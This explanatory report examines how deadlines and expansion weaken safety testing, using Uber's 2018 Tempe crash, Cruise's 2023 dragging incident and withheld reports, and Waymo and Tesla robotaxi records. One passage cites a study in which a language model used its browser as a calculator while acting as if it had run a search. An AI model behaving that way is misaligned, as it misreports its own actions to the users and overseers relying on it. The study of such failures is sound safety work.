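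The figures may overstate how much test driving is needed, because they are based on test driving alone. Developers can also gather evidence from simulators, closed tracks and analysis of the design. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need such methods, and that some uncertainty will remain even with them.

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service answer billions a day. To get more information from each test query, they estimate its chance of producing a harmful answer, however small, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is precise enough to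 warn a developer of trouble, but not to certify a low rate of harmful answers. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use.

### Same number of trials, weaker test

A deadline can weaken a test even if the number of trials stays the same. Difficult cases often take longest to collect, so a rushed team tends to test on the cases it already has. Suppose a head-scan program misses bleeding in 0.1% of clear scans and 5% of blurred ones, and one scan in ten at a working hospital is blurred. Its miss rate there will be 0.59%. If only one in fifty of the stored scans is blurred, the team will measure a rate of about 0.2%. Adding more scans from the same collection would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 0.59%.

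Driving has the same problem. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that deaths per mile are about five times as high on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road as on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. A driverless car that stayed on the Turnpike and matched Pennsylvania's average death rate would be more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

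Testing only the hardest cases doesn't give the true failure rate either. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults, which should favour difficult cases, from testing to decide whether a product is reliable enough, which should reflect ordinary use. The number of faults found is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A team short of time can combine the two kinds of testing by including extra dangerous cases and then correcting for their true frequency, but only if it knows that frequency.

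Repetition is another easy way to fill a quota. If 400 scans come from 40 patients, and the program tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 40 trials than to 400. The bound is then about 7% instead of 0.75%.

When a schedule is tight, testing often starts before developers have finished the product, and they keep changing it while results come in. Some testers of general-purpose models have complained about this. Suppose a company runs 10,000 clean trials, retrains its program to add a feature, and runs 400 more. If the retraining could have affected anything, the company can rely only on the 400. If the change affected only one screen of the interface, most of the earlier evidence still counts, but someone has to take the time to make that argument. Koopman and Widen raise the same difficulty about driverless cars, whose developers add up miles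 across many software updates.

Even a test of the right model can mislead if the rest of the system differs from the live product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way for OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad ones. One fault in GPT-5.4 was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They trace the largest errors mainly to differences between the test set-up and the live service. Had the two matched, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

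A test also does little good if its results come too late to act on. Suppose a company can run 400 trials a week and finds a serious fault in the last week before launch. It can delay, launch with the fault, or fix the program and launch an untested version. To regain the bound of 0.03% for the repaired program without relying on the earlier trials, it would need 25 weeks to run 10,000 new clean trials. A plan with a fixed launch date and no time for repairs is therefore weak, however many trials it includes.

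### The case for releasing early

The simple launch model left out what users lose while they wait. For a product that saves lives, that loss can be larger than the harm from its remaining faults. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

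RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the study's 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the short term "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage of the study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves tried.

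In their guide to the model, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that it does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those figures, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Even across a large number of scenarios, the results show only what early release would achieve if the assumptions held.

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. By a rough calculation, driverless cars would save about 185 lives a year if they did 5% of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 27,000 if they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer. Almost all the benefit comes from the larger, safer fleet, so early release is worthwhile mainly if it makes that fleet arrive sooner.

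It will do so only if the cars improve with use. There is good reason to expect this, since developers train the software on driving data, and more cars on more kinds of road provide more of it. But the developer has to record the failures, learn the right lesson from them and send out an update that doesn't introduce new ones. Koopman and Widen point out that putting the same software in every car lets the whole fleet improve together but also lets one bad update cause many crashes at once. Developers also learn from test fleets with safety drivers, only more slowly, so the benefit of public use depends on how much it speeds up the learning. The argument is weaker for products that get little feedback. The developer of a hiring program, for instance, never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

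Early release must also avoid provoking a ban. Suppose it would bring the mature fleet forward by five years if all went well, but a bad crash could lead to a ban that set the fleet back by ten. Early release is then the better bet only if the chance of a ban is below one in three. Kalra acknowledged to RAND that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt" and said the right time to launch is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. People may demand a high level of safety. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey suggesting that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at a hundred times as safe.

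A more basic difficulty is telling when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. Under the formula in *Driving to Safety*, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in the death rate. A developer who relied on test driving could launch a car it sincerely believed was at least 10% safer when the car was in fact worse than a human driver. Kalra herself raised the measurement problem when the study came out. Her spouse was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the study.

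Even if the total number of deaths falls, some people may be in more danger than before. Koopman and Widen object that early release can put today's road users at greater risk for the benefit of future ones. They also quote another researcher's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, who never chose to take part. These objections are strongest when the car is worse than a human driver at launch, or when nobody knows whether it is.

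In 2017, US law let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year under a safety-based exemption from federal standards, and developers wanted a limit of up to 100,000. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, her testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Kalra (2017) suggested a compromise of starting with a small number and raising the limit once the cars had proved safe on the road. If 2,500 cars each drove 12,000 miles a year, they would take about nine years to cover the 275 million miles needed to assess their death rate, but only seven weeks to cover the 3.9 million needed to assess their injury rate.

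## Switching off a safeguard: Uber's test cars, 2017–2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had not launched the car and was carrying no customers, so the testing itself harmed someone who had no part in it. Tests of general-purpose models can also harm people who are not involved in them.

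The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its findings cover most of what happened, but there is much less evidence about why Uber weakened its safeguards.

### The test programme in Tempe

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars, and it started well behind Waymo, Google's sister company. Fortune (2017) reported that ATG's test cars drove 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 and just over 20,000 a week in early March. By then, Waymo had driven at least 636,000 miles in California alone. According to Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019), which drew on disclosures from a lawsuit by Waymo, Uber forecast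 in 2016 that it would make 13,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019. Four months later it raised the figure to more than 75,000.

Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. In November 2017 it also stopped carrying customers in the cars, to concentrate on development.

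The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* lists 254 operators and 40 cars at the Tempe site. Working 40 hours each, the operators could supply about 10,200 hours a week. Running every car day and night would take 6,720 operator hours a week with one operator per car and 13,440 with two, so using a second operator limited how far Uber could drive.

ATG had a technical team working on system safety, but no operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Uber banned operators from using phones at the wheel and filmed them, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy called for dismissing them, but the company dismissed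 nine and retrained the other nine.

No federal agency oversaw road tests of self-driving cars in 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had published voluntary guidance on 12 safety topics. It encouraged developers to submit assessments of their own programmes but did not approve or reject them. California required a permit, specialised training for operators and earlier tests in controlled conditions. Arizona required no application from a company that kept a person in the car, so Uber never filed one. Uber therefore had almost no legal testing standards to meet in Tempe.

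### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of a test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lights. The car's software combined data from lasers (lidar), radar and cameras to sort each object it detected into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. It then predicted the object's path from the usual behaviour of that class and the object's earlier positions. The NTSB reconstructed what the system recorded.

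| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned to Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
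| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the design also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its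 operators to watch for them.

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded when that second began. Afterwards, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

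The lost second may have mattered less than it seems. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But braking could build up only at a limited rate, so the car would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph. The software had already taken more than four seconds to recognise that Herzberg was in the car's path.

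The car, a Volvo XC90, had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, and they assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also drove a standard XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

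With both braking systems out of action, preventing a crash depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

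### The engineering case for holding back the brakes

Uber said it suppressed the brakes because of false alarms, which are common in software still in development. Suppose a test car meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles but detects a false one every 100 miles. If it brakes hard every time, it will make about 1,000 needless emergency stops for each useful one, and each needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.

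Uber's accident records give this argument some support. They list 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before Herzberg's death. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking. In its final report, it accepts that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable from a technical point of view.

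Uber also had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's system. Both companies told investigators that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber also cited incompatibility as its reason and admitted underestimating how hard the operators' job would be.

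That admission matters because both arguments depend on the operator. Delaying braking for a second does little harm if someone is watching the road with a foot over the pedal. But people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it improves. Researchers had documented this "automation complacency" in aviation and other industries since at least the 1990s. The operator in Tempe had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would also have made it much harder to watch television at the wheel. A lone operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

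### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

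The agency does not assign blame or legal liability, and it did not set out to judge whether Uber was rushing. It mentions no deadline, competitor or planned demonstration in its 19 findings. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that Uber removed the second operator because testing was going so well that it no longer saw a need for one. If he was right, the decision was closer to the drift that preceded the *Challenger* disaster than to a response to time pressure.

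### Evidence of motive

Most of the evidence that Uber was in a hurry comes from a Business Insider investigation published in November 2018. It is based on interviews with seven unnamed current and former ATG employees, and on internal emails, meeting notes and other documents. The employees said ATG's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017, would close the unit. The leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year.

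In November 2017, a member of the product team sent out a document that called for "rider-experience metrics" and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

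The documents are good evidence that Uber wanted a smooth demonstration and that engineers restricted emergency manoeuvres two days later, although the documents are available only through a journalist's account. The evidence that leaders feared closure is mainly anonymous testimony. The claim that the first document led to the second is an inference from their dates. The engineers could have made the same decision because of the false-alarm problem, even with no demonstration planned.

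Employees also complained that Uber paid bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received the bonuses and that it had recently ended them. Its safety report conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The industry had judged cars by how far they drove without human help, which could discourage operators from taking control when they should. The concession carries more weight than the employees' account of the bonuses because it came from Uber.

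The best evidence that Uber's executives could have known of the danger is an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. The Information obtained the email and reported that he sent it to the head of ATG, the vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his warning that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller also wrote that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. According to Smart Cities Dive, he said that operators had to take control every one to three miles and that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. The Verge (2018) reported that he recommended going back to two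 operators. He left Uber that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

Miller signed his warning before anyone knew how events would turn out, so hindsight can't have influenced it. But his figures are hard to reconcile with the records Uber gave investigators. Damage nearly every other day would mean about a dozen cases in February alone, while Uber's list of 37 over 18 months averages about two a month. The list covers only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may also have counted damage from manual driving. The executives received his email too late for it to explain decisions they had made the previous autumn. The passages that news outlets quoted cover accidents, training and discipline, but not Uber's reasons for those decisions.

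### What Uber changed before it resumed testing

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and commissioned an internal and an external review. It returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

| | At the time of the crash | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in each car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Recordings that managers seldom watched | A camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor |
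| Volvo's automatic braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Held back for one second, then used only if it could prevent a crash | Immediate, even if it could only soften a crash |
| Objects whose class changes | Earlier positions discarded | Earlier positions kept |
| Jaywalking | Not considered | Considered |
| Operational safety | Under the head of operations | Separate team, independent of development |
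| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

To run Volvo's braking alongside its own software, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. Resolving the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's braking therefore took nine months at most, though this doesn't show how obvious or expensive the solution would have looked in 2017. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing the brakes, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, so the concern about false alarms could still have been justified at 45 mph.

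Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time to avoid her. This improvement is weak evidence that Uber neglected a known fault in March, because a fault is easier to fix after an accident has exposed it and Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash. The return of the second operator is stronger evidence, because Uber was restoring a safeguard that it had already used and removed.

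The internal review also recommended that Uber "consistently" require software to pass offline tests and a set of track tests before going on the road, which implies that Uber had not always done so. This fits what ATG employees told Business Insider. One of them called the unit's simulation testing before the crash "almost nonexistent".

### Which corners Uber cut

Removing the second operator comes closest to meeting the definition. Uber's test procedure had required two people, and Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber could have known the risk from decades of research on complacency. The people of Tempe, who bore part of that risk, had no say in the change, and no outside body had agreed to it, though Uber could argue that it had changed its procedure openly and given its staff a better tool. Uber probably made the change partly to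 save time, since it said the change let it put more test cars on the road. The change also saved money, and Uber's explanation doesn't show which mattered more.

Uber should also have supervised its operators more closely, because it had written the phone rule and installed cameras it could have used to enforce it. Nobody has shown that it neglected the recordings to save time, and this looks more like a routine violation. It is also unclear whether Uber was trying to save time in its handling of the offline and track tests. The reason it had no safety plan is unknown too. It had a standard to work from, because SAE International, an industry body, had published guidelines in 2015 for road tests of self-driving cars, including advice on training and supervising operators.

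The two braking decisions are the most striking parts of the story, but they are also the weakest evidence of corner-cutting. No federal rule required automatic braking, and Uber and Volvo both gave a technical reason for switching off Volvo's system. The engineers who restricted emergency manoeuvres gave a safety reason, and the evidence for a different motive is largely a gap of two days. The NTSB found that both decisions increased the danger, but that does not show they were made hastily.

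The evidence suggests that the pressure came more from fear of closure than from fear that a rival would launch first. The deadlines employees described were the chief executive's ride and Uber's own public demonstration. Rivals still mattered, because ATG was vulnerable partly because it was so far behind Waymo, and employees spoke of pressure to catch up. But even if every robotaxi company had agreed to slow down, ATG's leaders would still have had to persuade Khosrowshahi that the unit was worth its cost, which employees put at $600 million a year or more.

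The pressure also continued after the crash. At a meeting in September 2018, ATG's senior leaders heard that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents seen by Business Insider. Three months later, Uber's test cars went back on the road with two operators in each.

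## Expanding faster than the evidence: Cruise and other robotaxis

A company can test a system well at one scale and still cut a corner by expanding its use before anyone understands the results. It might add more cars, another city or a new type of road, or remove the safety driver. A company that moves to the next stage of a release while incidents from the last one remain unexplained has skipped a necessary review, even if it ran every planned test.

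No company can find every fault before it expands, because some show up only at scale. Suppose a dangerous combination of events arises once in 5 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will encounter it about every 500 days, and a fleet of 1,000 will encounter it about every 50 days. A larger fleet finds rare faults sooner, but it exposes the public to them in the process. How the company responds to the warnings it already has therefore matters a good deal.

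### Cruise before the crash

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. It also operated in Phoenix and Austin, and that year it announced plans for Houston, Dallas, Miami, Nashville and other cities. GM and Cruise had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and GM had spoken of $50 billion a year by 2030. These targets gave Cruise a reason to grow quickly, but they aren't evidence of how it tested its cars.

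Unlike Uber in Arizona, Cruise needed permits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates safety, had let it remove the safety driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission had let it charge for rides. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes tension between Cruise and the city over cars that blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews. The commission approved wider paid service in August 2023 after contentious hearings. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, and Cruise agreed.

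### How the car came to drag a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light changed, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman walked into the crosswalk against the signal, crossed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the Cruise car's lane, and fled.

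Koopman reconstructed what the Cruise car's software did from two documents Cruise had commissioned. The software had tracked the woman for half a minute and correctly predicted that she would leave the car's lane before it arrived. So the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was in the lane. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when someone is in a crosswalk. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan crossed, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them.

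The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's camera. About a second later, the software lost track of her, and from then on it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead. If the car had braked immediately, it would not have hit her. Instead, the car sped up slightly, and the software sent its first braking command half a second later, in response to an object it could not identify. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

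The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It inferred the type of impact from the tracks of nearby objects just beforehand, but the woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of another crash. Pulling over is sensible if the car has a scraped door and is blocking a lane, but dangerous if someone is underneath it.

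The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped again because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Without that, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

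### Three claims about Cruise

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report for Cruise and GM, and a technical analysis accompanied it. Both excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. They support three claims to different degrees: that the design had gaps, that pressure to expand caused them, and that Cruise withheld facts afterwards.

The technical analysis strongly supports the claim that the design had gaps. It identified no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the car behaved as designed. It also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Some Cruise staff defended the design by calling the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but a robotaxi company should expect that other drivers will sometimes hit people near its cars. Because its scope was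 limited, the analysis does not show whether better testing would have exposed the gaps.

Neither document shows that pressure to expand caused them. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that its motives seem to have been business and publicity more than safety. A safety driver could have kept the car still after the impact, and might have stopped it before it reached the woman. Cruise already knew about the trouble with emergency crews, so this argument doesn't rest only on hindsight. Those incidents suggest that the cars weren't ready, but they don't explain why Cruise went ahead.

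Koopman also suggests that criticism of stalled cars could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. If that is right, some of the pressure came from people who wanted clear streets, and an agreement with Waymo to slow down would not have removed it. It is also unclear which check Cruise should have made but didn't. It had the permits it needed, and it cut its fleet when the DMV asked. The best candidate is a review of the earlier incidents before it added cars or removed drivers. Judging that would require the criteria Cruise used for those decisions, which are among the safety practices the commissioned report excluded.

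The evidence that Cruise withheld facts is much stronger. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company spoke to regulators and journalists on 3 October. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. It left the dragging out of its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that day and out of a follow-up on 11 October. A paralegal drafted the first report, but the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a narrative with the same omission.

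Cruise concealed the dragging from some agencies but not others. On 3 October, it showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials and discussed the dragging with them. The DMV said it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure to tell the DMV partly to a bad internet connection during the meeting, and also to "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm had interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors but not the DMV's staff. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, so the claim of concealment no longer depends on the commissioned report.

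The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars on 2 November. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. The fines were small by comparison: $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only reason.

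### What companies have to report

Cruise filed its incomplete reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. In 2023, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update after ten days. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025. Waymo points out that the order covers crashes with minor damage, many of which human drivers never report to the police.

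The order does not require companies to publish how many miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without the company's help. It also covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that delays a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything may never appear in the data. Such incidents were the main warning about Cruise, and Waymo has since had similar trouble. The public heard about them from city officials, a school district and drivers who posted videos.

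### Waymo's record and its repairs

Waymo grew out of a Google project that began testing in 2009, and it opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. According to 2026 posts on Waymo's blog, a trained specialist supervises the cars when the company first enters a city. Waymo then removes the specialist and carries its own employees, then invited riders, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, the invited stage lasted from February to August 2026 and included more than 100,000 riders.

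Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it publishes crash rates for five metropolitan areas alongside estimates for human drivers on similar streets.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

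These rates correspond to about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used federal crash reports and released the list of crashes, so other researchers can check it. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in the all-injury comparison, so the other two may understate its advantage. None of these problems is likely to explain a twentyfold difference, and the data are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where Waymo collected them.

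The evidence doesn't cover every road or every kind of harm. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmarks also leave out freeways. Even with a perfect record, 271 million miles would be slightly too few to assess the cars' death rate.

Waymo has since had some of its worst trouble on freeways. It began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of driving on California freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It paused the rides in May 2026 because its cars had entered closed construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's June recall filing described more than a dozen such entries, and that the company resumed freeway rides later in the year.

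The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but did not yet have a permanent fix.

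Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses in the 2025–26 school year, according to a letter from the district's lawyer cited by The Robot Report. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo then agreed to a recall but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

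One later failure involved a person as well as the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still loading. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the new software.

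Waymo put cars back on freeways, and kept them running near schools, with repairs that had not solved the problem. That fits the pattern of expanding before understanding earlier results, but it doesn't prove that Waymo cut corners. A repair can pass a reasonable set of tests and still fail in traffic. To determine whether Waymo cut corners, an investigator would need to know what tests it ran before it resumed service and whether anyone shortened them to save time.

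### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. Tesla was slow to remove these monitors. In August 2026, 14 months after the launch, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them.

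Growth was much faster after that. Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and more than 1 million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Tesla also introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Tesla plans to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December.

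Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla would need about 18 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. It had reported only about 1 million unsupervised miles when it introduced the Cybercab, which a passenger cannot take over. Tesla may have useful results from simulations and supervised driving, but the unsupervised miles it had reported were too few to show that the Cybercab was safe enough to launch.

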